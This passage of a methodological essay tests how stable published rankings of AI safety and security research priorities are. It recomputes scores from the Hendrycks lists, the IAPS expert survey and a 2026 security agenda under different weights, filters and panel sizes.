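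The ranges above come from comparing problems as different as global health and factory farming. Areas within alignment research probably vary less in importance, so the same weights would not apply to them.

### What happened when one group scored its list twice

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives each of 12 machine-learning safety problems one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and defines each level in words. For example, a problem gets one dot for neglectedness if it is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and three if those conferences consistently publish few papers on it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) scores a revised list of 12. A post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, which Hendrycks co-wrote, has the same 36 scores with a short reason for each, so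 it helps explain the 2022 table but is not a third independent set of scores.

The dots give an order but not a quantity. Three dots are better than two, but the definitions don't specify whether they are twice as good or 100 times as good. Neither paper adds up the dots, and Hendrycks and colleagues call their table a rough sketch. All totals and comparisons below are new calculations.

Six problems appear on both lists under the same or similar names. The scores are in the order importance, neglectedness, tractability.

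| Problem | 2021 scores | 2022 scores | 2021 total | 2022 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Anomaly detection | 3, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Hidden functionality (2022: trojans) | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Value clarification | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Improving leaders' decisions | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Adversarial robustness | 2, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 5 | 6 |

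Four of the 18 scores changed, each by one dot. The six problems form 15 pairs, and six of these changed. In five a lead became a tie, and in one a tie became a lead, so no pair reversed. Hidden functionality is the loosest match, because the 2021 entry also covered dangerous abilities that emerge unexpectedly as models grow. Without that problem, four of 15 scores and three of ten pairs changed.

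That is fairly reassuring about the overall order, though two tables from overlapping authors a year apart would be expected to agree. Hendrycks explains that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk, while the 2022 list considers the problems in terms of that risk. Both importance scores that changed went up, which may reflect this change of purpose more than any new evidence.

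First place was less stable. Dominance depends only on which score is higher, so it holds however large the steps between dots are. In 2021, ten of the 12 problems were dominated, and only anomaly detection (spotting unusual inputs or behaviour) and cyberdefence could come first. In 2022, cyberdefence could still come first, but anomaly detection could not. Honest AI, power aversion (training models not to seek more power than they need) and moral decision-making could also come first, all with identical scores of 3, 3 and 2.

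Anomaly detection lost one dot for tractability between 2021 and 2022. Without that loss, it would still be undominated in 2022 and tied for first on total dots. The reason given for the lower score is that detecting anomalies in images is among the hardest problems in image understanding, and that progress has been slow. Hendrycks adds that progress may be slow because the field is small. If so, low investment is reducing the tractability score, which is supposed to be separate from it.

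The overlap works in the other direction for power aversion. The post bases the area's tractability score partly on the abundance of easy early progress, which it attributes to almost nobody having worked on the area. The same lack of work earns the area three dots for neglectedness. The 2021 definitions make this double counting likely because "obvious low-hanging fruit" is part of the test for three dots on tractability.

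The leaders tie whether their dots are added or multiplied (each has a product of 18), so ranking them requires weights. In 2021, anomaly detection has an extra dot for importance and cyberdefence an extra dot for neglectedness. Anomaly detection leads if going from two dots to three multiplies importance by more than it multiplies neglectedness, and cyberdefence leads if it multiplies importance by less. In 2022, whether cyberdefence or the three new leaders rank first depends in the same way on importance and tractability.

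Adding the dots also gives importance less influence than it appears to have. Every problem on both lists has at least two dots for importance, so it can change a total by at most one point, while neglectedness and tractability can each change it by two. In the 80,000 Hours tables, however, importance has the widest range of the three criteria.

### Redrawing the list

Dividing the problems differently caused bigger changes. The 2021 entry "representative outputs" covered both calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty, and scored 3, 2 and 2, totaling 7. The 2022 list separates these topics. Interpretable uncertainty, which includes calibration, totals 5 and ties for last, while honest AI totals 8 and ties for first. A funder who followed the 2021 table might have split money evenly between work that the 2022 table ranks at opposite ends.

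A well-known weakness of the framework is that a problem's ranking depends on how it is defined. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that narrow, carefully chosen problems tend to beat broad ones, so that fighting malaria looks more pressing than global health, and that a motivated person could make a problem look better by redefining it. In an extreme example from critics, the "cause" is helping one poor person who gets no aid. Its funding is zero, so its neglectedness is infinite, even though helping this person does no more good per dollar than helping anyone else. Defenders reply that the framework fails only in such edge cases, and that comparing malaria with diabetes is still meaningful.

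A broad definition can also inflate a problem's score if the scorer uses it only for importance. The scorer considers everything that solving the broad problem would achieve, but counts only the few people who work under that problem's name. 80,000 Hours therefore advises scorers to assess scale and neglectedness together, using the same definition for both.

Cooperative AI, which aims to make AI systems better at cooperating with people and each other, has three dots for neglectedness, for example, because few researchers work on it. But a commenter on Hendrycks's post cited a count of nearly 10,000 papers in 2020 on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI agents together. If even a modest part of that work counts, three dots is hard to defend. With one dot, the area's total would fall from 7 to 5, tied for the lowest on the list.

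Interpretability shows more clearly how the choice of criteria can change a ranking. It came first in Critch's table at equal weights, but in the 2022 table, where it is called "transparency", it ties for last, with 3 for importance and 1 each for neglectedness and tractability. Both sources rated its potential benefit highly. Critch gave it a joint-highest 8 for helpfulness, and Hendrycks and Mazeika gave it the maximum for importance. The difference comes from the other criteria. Critch's "neglect" did not measure how much attention an area receives, while the 2022 neglectedness score is low because the area already had plenty of funding. The 2022 table also includes tractability, on which transparency scored badly because it had failed to find "a solid line of attack". That judgement is four years old, but the example still shows that changing the weights cannot always offset the choice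 of criteria. No weighting of the 2022 scores would put transparency first, because other problems dominate it.

### Is the factorisation worth the trouble?

Some critics think that funders should skip the three factors and estimate the good done per dollar directly. If someone can already judge what share of a problem another $1 million would solve, they don't need to know how much money the problem already receives. Scoring neglectedness as a merit also assumes that returns diminish, whereas a direct estimate can account for areas where returns increase at first, for example because a new field needs a minimum number of researchers before they can build on each other's work.

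The usual reply is that the separate questions are easier to answer. Few people could say how much good another $1,000 would do in technical AI safety, but more might make a reasonable guess at the value of solving the problem, the current spending and the effect of doubling that spending. Separate estimates also let others see which estimate they disagree with. This seems right for a first pass over a long list, where spending is often the only factor that anyone can look up. A funder choosing between two or three leading areas would probably learn more by asking what specific projects the money would buy.

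Cotton-Barratt's model of unsolved problems gives the framework some independent support, because he did not set out to reproduce it. In the model, the benefit of immediate investment is *kB*/*z*, where *k* is tractability, *B* is the benefit of having a solution a year earlier and 1/*z* reflects how little anyone has invested. The model relies on returns that diminish with total investment, so it cannot be used to answer critics who doubt that assumption.

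Even a correct ranking of this kind applies only to the next dollar. In the invented example, D leads C by 2.4 to 1 because funders spend only $5 million on it. If returns are logarithmic, the value of another dollar halves each time spending doubles, so a single $7 million grant would bring D's funding to $12 million and erase its lead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the same can happen with researchers, since neglected problems become overcrowded if everyone moves to them. A student can ignore this because one person barely changes the size of a field, but a large funder has to plan for several areas at once.

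### Values inside the importance score

The algebra removes the weights between the three factors, but importance still needs weights within it to combine different kinds of good in one unit. The 80,000 Hours table for scale gives the same score, 10, to a 0.01% reduction in the risk of extinction and to saving 10 million years of healthy life each year. The organisation calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and very sensitive to people's values, including how much they care about future generations and animals.

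A problem whose solution would cut extinction risk by 0.01% scores 10, and a health problem whose solution would save a million years of healthy life each year scores 8. Someone who values reducing extinction risk at a hundredth of the table's rate would take four points off the first problem. The health problem would then lead by two points, even though the factual estimates are unchanged.

The value placed on avoiding catastrophe matters a great deal when comparing causes, such as AI safety and global health, but much less when comparing alignment research areas. If every area's importance is its effect on existential risk, changing that value multiplies all the scores by the same constant and doesn't change their order. Evidence that a ranking of causes depends on moral views therefore doesn't show that a ranking of alignment research areas does.

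Values can still change the ranking when research areas produce different kinds of benefit. Hendrycks and colleagues marked which risks each of their 12 problems directly reduces. All 12 reduce future risks, but three (value learning, value clarification and informed decision-making) do not reduce the risk that an individual system fails in the near term. A funder who cares only about such failures would drop those three, whatever their scores for neglectedness and tractability.

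## Does the order in the largest expert survey survive a change of weights?

The IAPS survey is the largest expert ranking of alignment and security research areas. It has only two criteria, so the weight on importance determines the whole weighting. O'Brien and colleagues published average scores for 76 areas, and the reweighted totals, ranks and thresholds below are new calculations from those averages. The published averages are rounded to two decimals, but the number of raters usually determines the exact value. For example, an average of 4.67 from three raters must be 14/3.

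### What the respondents scored

Respondents picked one or more of 20 categories that matched their expertise, then rated the areas inside them. For each area they marked how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
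- Tractability: about $10 million of extra targeted funding over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The promise score, the product of the two averages, can run from 1 to 25.

An agreement scale measures how strongly raters endorse a claim, not how large they think the effect would be. A rater might answer 5 whether convinced that an area would prevent accidents with hundreds of deaths or that it would prevent human extinction. The units therefore don't cancel as they do in the 80,000 Hours formula, and the promise score is better read as a rule of thumb that favors areas that do well on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues defend the fixed threshold as a concrete one that experts from different backgrounds can judge, and compare it with the numerical safety goals of nuclear regulators.

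The other 29 of the 105 areas, including all four under accountability, have no rank because each had fewer than three raters on at least one criterion. Accountability was one of only four areas in Critch's table that could come first, but no choice of weights can bring it into this ranking.

The experts answered the survey between December 2024 and March 2025. The results came out in May 2025 with a warning that reasoning models had already raised new problems. The scores are still useful for testing the method, but a funder should not use them as a current list of priorities.

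### Moving the weight on importance

The table shows the four leading areas and five others whose places depend heavily on the weights.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise rank | Rank on importance alone | Rank on tractability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 | 4.25 | 1 | Joint 1 | Joint 2 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | 2 | Joint 5 | 1 |
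| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3 | Joint 3 | Joint 2 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 | Joint 5 | 10 |
| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities | 4.25 | 4.25 | 9 | Joint 19 | Joint 2 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of model reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 | Joint 1 | Joint 38 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 | Joint 7 | Joint 46 |
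| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 | Joint 7 | Joint 63 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 | Joint 3 | Joint 71 |

The first area, emergence and task-specific scaling patterns, tries to forecast which new abilities will appear as models grow. It scores at least as high as every other area on importance, and only CBRN evaluations, which test whether models could help someone build such weapons, score higher on tractability. Emergence therefore dominates 74 of the other 75 areas. CBRN evaluations come first if importance weighs less than 0.2, and emergence comes first above that. If all weights are equally likely, their first-rank shares are 20% and 80%. (When importance takes all the weight, emergence ties with mechanistic understanding of model reasoning.)

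This lead is far more stable than interpretability's in Critch's table. The weight on importance would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.2 to end it, while a fall of about 0.05 in one weight ended interpretability's. The lead still calls for some caution because the perfect score for importance comes from only three raters. One respondent also worried that work on emergence could speed up dual-use capabilities and so offset its benefits. Reweighting cannot account for that risk because, unlike Critch's helpfulness score, neither IAPS criterion explicitly counts harmful uses against an area.

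The same four areas are also in the top four for any weight on importance from 0.15 to 0.68, although their order changes. A funder who can pay for only four areas would therefore choose the same ones at any weight in that range.

The choice of weights matters more further down the ranking. The next table compares the top ten at six weightings with the top ten by promise score. It also tracks one area, access control (ways to restrict and verify access to a model's weights).

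| Weight on importance | Top-ten overlap with the promise ranking | Rank of access control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | Joint 71 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 47 |
| 0.6 | 9 | Joint 26 |
| 0.8 | 8 | Joint 11 |
| 1 | 5 | Joint 3 |

The same ten areas make up the top ten when the weight on importance is between 0.36 and 0.50, and at least nine of them remain when it is between 0.31 and 0.66. Half the list changes only when tractability has almost no weight. Two top tens drawn at random from the 76 areas would share about one area, so an overlap of five is still well above chance.

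### Equal weights, added or multiplied

Adding the two averages with equal weights, instead of multiplying them, gives the same top eight areas in the same order, apart from two ties. CBRN evaluations tie with the evaluation of deception for second place, and two multi-agent areas tie for seventh.

Adding and multiplying the scores give slightly different rankings around tenth place. Three areas have scores that sum to 8.5: quantifying cyber threats (4.25 and 4.25), managing conflicts between different values (4.5 and 4), and mechanistic understanding of model reasoning (5 and 3.5). Their products are 18.06, 18.00 and 17.50. When two areas have the same sum, the one with more balanced scores has the higher product, so mechanistic understanding drops from joint ninth to twelfth under multiplication.

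Otherwise the two rules behave almost identically here. In the top ten, importance averages about 4.6 and tractability about 4.2, so an extra point of importance adds about 4.2 to the promise score and an extra point of tractability adds about 4.6. The promise score is therefore close to a weighted sum with a weight of 0.48 on importance, which is within the range where the top ten does not change.

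However, equal weights need not mean equal influence. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. If publications have seven times the variance of the other two and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the total. Teaching and administration each account for less than 2%, with importance measured by the squared correlation with the total.

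The imbalance in the IAPS scores is much milder. Importance has a standard deviation of about 0.66 and tractability 0.49. With equal weights, importance correlates with the total at 0.91 and tractability at 0.83. Standardising the scores first would correct this, and is equivalent to giving the original importance scores a weight of 0.43. Rescaling each criterion from 0 to 100 is equivalent to a weight of 0.40. Both weights leave the top ten unchanged, whereas in Critch's table a different area ranks first when the scores are standardised.

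Paruolo and colleagues identify a second distortion that standardising does not remove. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, each has almost three times the influence of publications on the total, because the two tend to move it in the same direction. The distortion requires at least three criteria, because two standardised, equally weighted criteria always correlate equally with the total.

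### Why the leaders hold and the security areas move

Importance and tractability have a correlation of about 0.51 across the 76 areas. In Dawes's example, two totals that each doubled the weight on a different criterion correlated at 0.80. Totals calculated the same way from the IAPS scores correlate at 0.93, so a moderate disagreement about weights leaves most of the list in roughly the same order.

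The correlation also holds among the top-ranked areas, which was not true of Critch's scores. The top areas in the IAPS survey score high on both criteria, and one area dominates the other in 31 of the 45 pairs within the top ten. Last place is even more secure, because every other area dominates optimisation and loss landscape analysis (the mathematics of how networks train), which averages 2.00 for importance and 2.33 for tractability.

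Security areas do not follow this pattern. O'Brien and colleagues list nine areas with high importance but much lower tractability, and six of them concern the security of models or hardware. Access control has the largest gap, at two points. O'Brien and colleagues think much of this work needs complex solutions spanning hardware, software and machine learning, and probably larger, multi-year programmes.

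"Control mechanisms for untrusted models", which covers ways to keep a system safe even if it tries to evade control, scores 4.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Access control scores 0.75 higher on importance but 1.5 lower on tractability, so the order of the two areas depends on the weights. If importance has weight *w* and tractability has weight 1 − *w*, they tie when 0.75*w* = 1.5(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 2/3. Access control therefore ranks higher when importance gets more than twice the weight of tractability, even though the published ranking puts it 29 places below control mechanisms.

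Access control enters the top ten only when its weight reaches about 0.81. The threshold is 0.89 for confidential computing, which protects data and model weights while a computer is using them, and about 0.95 for supply chain integrity. Few readers who count tractability at all would choose weights this extreme. Reweighting is therefore a weak argument for keeping security work on a shortlist, and a funder who wants to keep it there would make a stronger case by disputing the tractability scores.

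### A shortlist that skips its own filter

O'Brien and colleagues present a shortlist of the 15 "most promising" areas. They state that they kept only areas averaging at least 4, which stands for "agree", on both criteria. The printed shortlist does not follow this rule. It consists of the first 15 areas by promise score, two of which fall short on tractability:

| Change needed to apply the filter | Promise rank | Importance | Tractability |
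|---|---|---|---|
| Remove safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 11 | 4.57 | 3.86 |
| Remove mechanistic understanding and limits of model reasoning | 12 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Add transparency, information asymmetries and communication protocols | 16 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Add pluralistic value alignment | 19 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Of the 76 areas, 15 pass the filter. The shortlist also has 15 areas, but two of them fail the filter. The discussion in the same document ranks evaluation methodology 12th, which is its place after filtering, but the printed table puts it 14th. This suggests that the authors applied the filter at some stage and that the table came from an unfiltered version.

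The mistake doesn't change the top ten, because all ten pass the filter. But it affects anyone who funds from the whole shortlist, and it shows how a cut-off can matter more than a modest change of weights. The filter excludes any area with an average tractability score below 4, however important the area is. Multi-agent safety therefore loses its place to pluralistic value alignment, the design of systems that can accommodate several sets of values, despite having the higher promise score (17.63 against 16.00). Multi-agent safety's average tractability score is 27/7, or about 3.86, so it would have reached 4 and passed if one of the seven raters had scored it one point higher.

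The filter may not improve the list. It makes sense for a funder who would regret paying for work that turns out to be unimportant or intractable. But for someone who accepts more risk of failure in return for a larger benefit, dropping one of the two areas with a perfect importance score seems like a poor choice.

### How a budget acts as a hidden weight

A different sum of money or deadline in the tractability question would have changed the scores and, even with the same formula, could have changed how much each criterion counted relative to the others.

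Suppose respondents had considered a much larger budget, and that this halved the gap between each area's tractability score and the maximum of 5. Access control would rise from 2.75 to 3.875, and emergence from 4.25 to 4.625. The areas would keep the same order on tractability, but their scores would be closer together, so importance would have more effect on the ranking. Multiplying the importance averages by the new tractability averages moves access control from 44th to 21st and mechanistic understanding of model reasoning from 12th to 5th. Two areas drop out of the top ten. If the budget were so large that every area scored 5 on tractability, the promise score would rank the areas by importance alone.

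The assumption is artificial and probably understates the change. A larger budget should help expensive work more than work that $10 million already covers, so the security areas might gain more than half the distance. With all other scores fixed, the tractability of mechanistic understanding only has to rise from 3.5 to just over 3.6 for it to reach the top ten.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this bias against slow or expensive research. In their defence, $10 million over two years is a practical scale for funders making near-term decisions, and they wanted to show the value of the next contribution rather than of "grand-challenge"-style bets. They also publish the high-importance, low-tractability areas separately. For funders with more than $10 million and two to five years, they recommend coordinated programmes in AI-specific cybersecurity and infrastructure security. They suggest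 that governments are well placed to pay for access control and supply chain security.

That is a good defence of the question and the report, but the promise ranking is useful only to a funder with roughly that budget. A government with $200 million cannot correct the ranking just by raising the weight on importance, because that raises the score of every important area equally, including any that would make no progress with 20 times the money. It would need to ask the tractability question again with its own budget.

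### A security agenda with two different top tens

In a more recent exercise, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked separately which projects matter most and which give the best return on effort. *AI Security Priorities* is an agenda from the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and others. It covers the protection of AI systems, their use in cyber defence and attack, and the containment of agents that turn against their operators.

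The organisers first interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people at a workshop added ideas and scored the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each would take, and researchers counted existing work. The final comparison covered 68 projects and used this formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

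The last term divides the credit equally among the groups working on a problem, so a group that joins four others gets one fifth of the value. "Effort" includes organisational complexity and coordination as well as money.

Gekker and colleagues also converted the importance scores before averaging them. Ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 became −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the verbal descriptions the raters had seen. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4, compared with 1.25 times in the IAPS survey.

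| Project | Importance | Importance rank | Cost-effectiveness | Cost-effectiveness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 1 | 0.18 | Below 11 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 4 | 0.02 | Below 11 |
| Security assessment and auditing protocols | 36.83 | 8 | 1.74 | 2 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 11 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Hub for AI security resources | 8.75 | Below 11 | 2.29 | 1 |

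On these scores, the ten most important projects and the ten most cost-effective have one project in common, the assessment and auditing protocols. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the 68 projects would share about 1.5 on average. A project's place in the top ten for importance therefore gives no reason to expect it in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, even though importance is part of the cost-effectiveness formula.

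The authors count two projects that appear in both published top-ten lists, information sharing and the risk management framework. They elsewhere rank the framework 11th for importance, but merging three related projects on sharing information and incident reports freed a place for it in the importance list. They also left the assessment protocols out of the cost-effectiveness list, although the protocols ranked second there and were the only project to make both top tens on its scores.

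The framework's exact rank means little. If one of the 14 raters had given it a 5 instead of a 4, its average would have risen by at least 6.4 points, enough to take it from 11th to 6th. The authors acknowledge that their conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

A reader can combine the two lists by multiplying importance to the power 1 − *b* by cost-effectiveness to the power *b*, so that 0 reproduces the importance ranking and 1 the cost-effectiveness ranking. Although the two lists have different leaders, the assessment protocols, which the printed cost-effectiveness list omits, come first for every value of *b* from 0.10 to 0.84. Irregular sells security assessments and audits, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses, but the importance scores came from the workshop as a whole, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

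### Why the two surveys differ in stability

The top tens by importance and by promise score in the IAPS survey share five areas, while the comparable lists in the security agenda share one. The spread of the scores partly explains the difference. Among the agenda's 20 projects with published figures, importance varies about fivefold, but the divisor (effort multiplied by existing efforts plus one) varies more than 400-fold. The cost-effectiveness ranking therefore mostly reflects how easy and uncrowded a project is. In the IAPS survey, the two criteria have similar relative spreads, so neither dominates the ranking.

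These 20 projects are a biased sample, because each had to do well on at least one measure to appear in the table. The apparent conflict between importance and cost-effectiveness among them is partly a result of that selection. The overlap of one project is unaffected, since it comes from the rankings of all 68 projects.

The ranking may also look more stable than it should because the same people scored both criteria. IAPS respondents rated an area's importance and tractability on the same page, so anyone with a generally favourable view of the area could easily have marked both scores up, which would raise the correlation between the criteria. The IAPS study includes no test that could separate this effect from a real link between importance and tractability. Gekker and colleagues, by contrast, asked different people about importance and effort.

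Still, the trade-off is sharpest in the same areas in both exercises. Confidential computing is joint seventh for importance in the IAPS survey but has middling tractability. In the security agenda, it is fourth for importance but has the lowest published cost-effectiveness. Secure hardware for model weights shows a similar split. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the cost-effective projects as foundational ones, such as shared resources and incident response practices, and notes that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out. A small funder and a government could accept all these scores and still have good reason to start with very different projects.

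## How much does the ranking depend on who is asked?

Changing the weights leaves the scores as they are, but a different panel would have given different scores. Part of the difference would be due to chance, since even two panels invited from the same list of specialists would not produce identical averages. The rest would come from composition, if the new panel belonged to a different population, such as security engineers instead of machine-learning academics. Asking more people from the same population reduces the role of chance but not the effect of composition, so a large panel can give a precise answer that another population would reject. The ranks, standard errors and percentages below are new calculations from published figures unless the text credits them to a source.

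### How precise is an average from a few raters?

The leading area in the IAPS survey, emergence and task-specific scaling patterns, got its perfect importance score from three people. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the area would have ranked third, and an answer of 3 would have put it sixth.

Three raters is low even for this survey, but few areas had many. The median of the 76 ranked areas had six importance ratings, and six of the top ten areas had only three or four.

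The standard error measures how much an average rating is likely to vary by chance from one panel to the next. It equals the standard deviation of the individual ratings divided by the square root of the number of raters, so halving it takes four times as many raters. The population's average usually lies within two standard errors of the panel's average.

The area with the most ratings, 16 on each criterion, is the detection of latent capabilities, meaning abilities that a model has but that tests have missed. O'Brien and colleagues report a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 0.38 for its importance and 0.20 for its tractability. The standard errors are therefore √(0.38/16), or 0.15, and √(0.20/16), or 0.11. If the two errors are independent, they combine approximately as follows in the promise score, where *I* is importance and *T* is tractability:

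standard error of *I* × *T* = √[(*T* × error in *I*)² + (*I* × error in *T*)²]

This gives a standard error of about 0.8 for a promise score of 18.59. Two standard errors either way is a range of about 17.0 to 20.2, and within that range the area could rank anywhere from second to sixteenth if all the other scores stayed fixed. The same people rated both criteria, so the errors may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 1.0.

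O'Brien and colleagues published variances for the five areas on which raters agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The table shows the same calculation for six of these 15 areas.

| Research area | Raters (importance, tractability) | Promise score | Standard error | Ranks within two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 9, 9 | 19.70 | 1.4 | 1 to 16 |
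| Latent capabilities | 16, 16 | 18.59 | 0.8 | 2 to 16 |
| Multi-agent security | 7, 6 | 18.29 | 1.4 | 2 to 25 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14, 15 | 17.40 | 1.0 | 5 to 25 |
| Datacenter security | 7, 7 | 14.20 | 3.0 | 2 to 71 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12, 12 | 13.06 | 2.5 | 10 to 71 |

The first four areas clearly belong in the upper third of the list, but their order within it is mostly noise. The last two could belong almost anywhere. Twelve people rated verifiable architectures, twice the median for an area, but some thought the work very promising and others thought it hopeless, so the average matches almost nobody's view. A funder would learn more from hearing both groups' reasons than from the area's rank of 45th.

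Small panels also distort the top and bottom of a ranking. Averages of a few ratings vary more than averages of many, so areas with few raters tend to land at either end. In the IAPS ranking, eight areas had only three importance ratings. Three of them rank in the top 12, a disproportionate share, and the other five rank between 68th and 76th. Chance may not fully explain this, since four of the five low-ranked areas belong to one category, deep-learning theory, and the same three people may have rated all four.

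### Resampling the raters

The bootstrap estimates sampling error without a formula. An analyst draws a new panel at random from the people who took part, putting each person back after every draw, so some people count more than once and others not at all. The analyst recalculates the ranking, repeats this many times and counts how often each item takes each place.

The three raters gave CBRN evaluations an average of 4.67 for importance, so their ratings must have been two 5s and a 4. With so few ratings, every outcome of resampling them can be listed. The next table lists these outcomes, with everything else held fixed.

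| Importance ratings drawn | Probability | Promise score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 30% | 21.67 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 4 | 44% | 20.22 | 2 |
| 5, 4, 4 | 22% | 18.78 | 5 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4% | 17.33 | 14 |

The bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty in the average rating for the importance of emergence, because all three ratings are 5 and every resample averages 5.00. The standard error is zero for the same reason. Three identical ratings don't show that all specialists would answer 5.

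Researchers have run a full bootstrap on a ranking of research priorities in global health. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method asks experts whether each proposed research idea meets several criteria. A yes counts as 1, a no as 0 and "not sure" as 0.5, and the ideas are ranked by their scores across all the criteria. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, resampled the 91 experts who had scored 205 ideas for newborn health on five criteria. They drew 1,000 panels at each of a range of sizes from 15 to 90 and compared each panel's top 20 with the original top 20.

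| Experts in the resampled panel | Median overlap with the original top 20 |
|---|---|
| 15 | 12 |
| 55 | 15 |
| 90 | 16 |

Two random top-20 lists from the 205 ideas would share about two. The order of all 205 stabilized with fewer experts than the top 20 did, reaching a median rank correlation of 0.95 with the original at 45 experts. Yoshida and colleagues concluded that 45 to 55 experts are enough for a highly reproducible result, but about a quarter of the top 20 still changed at that size. Two separate panels would probably agree less than the table suggests, because the study compared every resample with the panel it came from, whereas separate panels would each have their own sampling error.

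Later exercises have used this finding as a rule of thumb. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* (2024) had 42 scorers and cites earlier simulations as evidence that 40 or more ensure a stable ranking. The health experts could score every idea on the list, so the standard applies to the number of raters per idea. The IAPS survey had 53 respondents but falls short of that standard, because they scored only areas within the categories they picked. Only three areas had as many as 15 importance ratings, the size of the smallest panel in the health study.

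### When two committees judge the same papers

The bootstrap simulates a second panel, but the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice used a real one. In 2014 its organisers sent about 10% of submissions, chosen at random, to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. The first committee accepted 43 papers, and the second accepted only 22 of those.

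The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, found that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, compared with the 35% that random decisions at the same acceptance rate would produce. The disagreement fell to 16% when the analysis treated two decisions as consistent if either committee had marked its decision as borderline.

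The results were much less reproducible near the top. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective:

| Papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same figure if decisions were random |
|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% (talks and spotlights only) | 88.8% | 96.9% |

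One committee picked 29 papers to highlight and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The second committee rejected 13 of the first committee's 29 outright. Organisers choose highlights partly by how many people a paper would interest, as well as by quality, so some extra disagreement was likely.

For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite decisions. Similarly, even if three raters all give an area 5 for importance, a different panel might rate it differently.

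To estimate where the disagreement comes from, Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three parts: a quality that all reviewers perceive (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper (1.27). Once leniency is removed, about half of the variation in scores reflects opinions that other reviewers did not share. A simulation based on these figures predicted that two committees would share about 63% of their accepted papers. The real figure was about 50%, but so few papers were accepted that the gap could be chance.

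The NeurIPS experiments cover only two years. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public reviews of 36,113 ICLR papers to estimate how often two committees for that conference would have disagreed between 2017 and 2025. The estimate was 20% to 25%, similar to the NeurIPS results. It comes from a statistical model instead of a second committee, and a check against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment suggested that the model can understate disagreement.

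An IAPS top ten drawn from 76 areas keeps 13% of the list, a slightly more selective cut than the one in the third row of the table. Another panel would not necessarily replace 63% of the ten, because judging an area differs from judging a paper. Reviewers have a finished paper, while survey respondents have only a short description of an area, though specialists may know an area better than a reviewer knows an unfamiliar paper. The pattern is more likely to carry over than the percentages. A cut that keeps the top third of a list should hold up better than one that keeps only the top few.

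Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. They also argue that when errors are unavoidable, it can be better for committees to make different errors, so that the same kind of paper is not rejected everywhere. The same could apply to research funding if several funders consult separate panels.

### Who rated what in the IAPS survey

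The 53 IAPS respondents were about a tenth of the 515 people invited. The organisers mainly invited people whose work they had listed as examples of each area. Respondents chose their own categories, so each area's score came from people who considered themselves knowledgeable about it, and the ranking compares averages from different groups. If specialists in one field are more enthusiastic than specialists in another, that will appear in the ranking as a difference between the areas.

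This arrangement has a clear advantage, since people who know a subject can better judge what $10 million could achieve in it. There is also some evidence that respondents did not simply promote their own fields, as the raters who chose deep-learning theory put all four of its areas among the bottom nine. But because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favoured their own research. They suggest that a future survey ask respondents to state their specialism.

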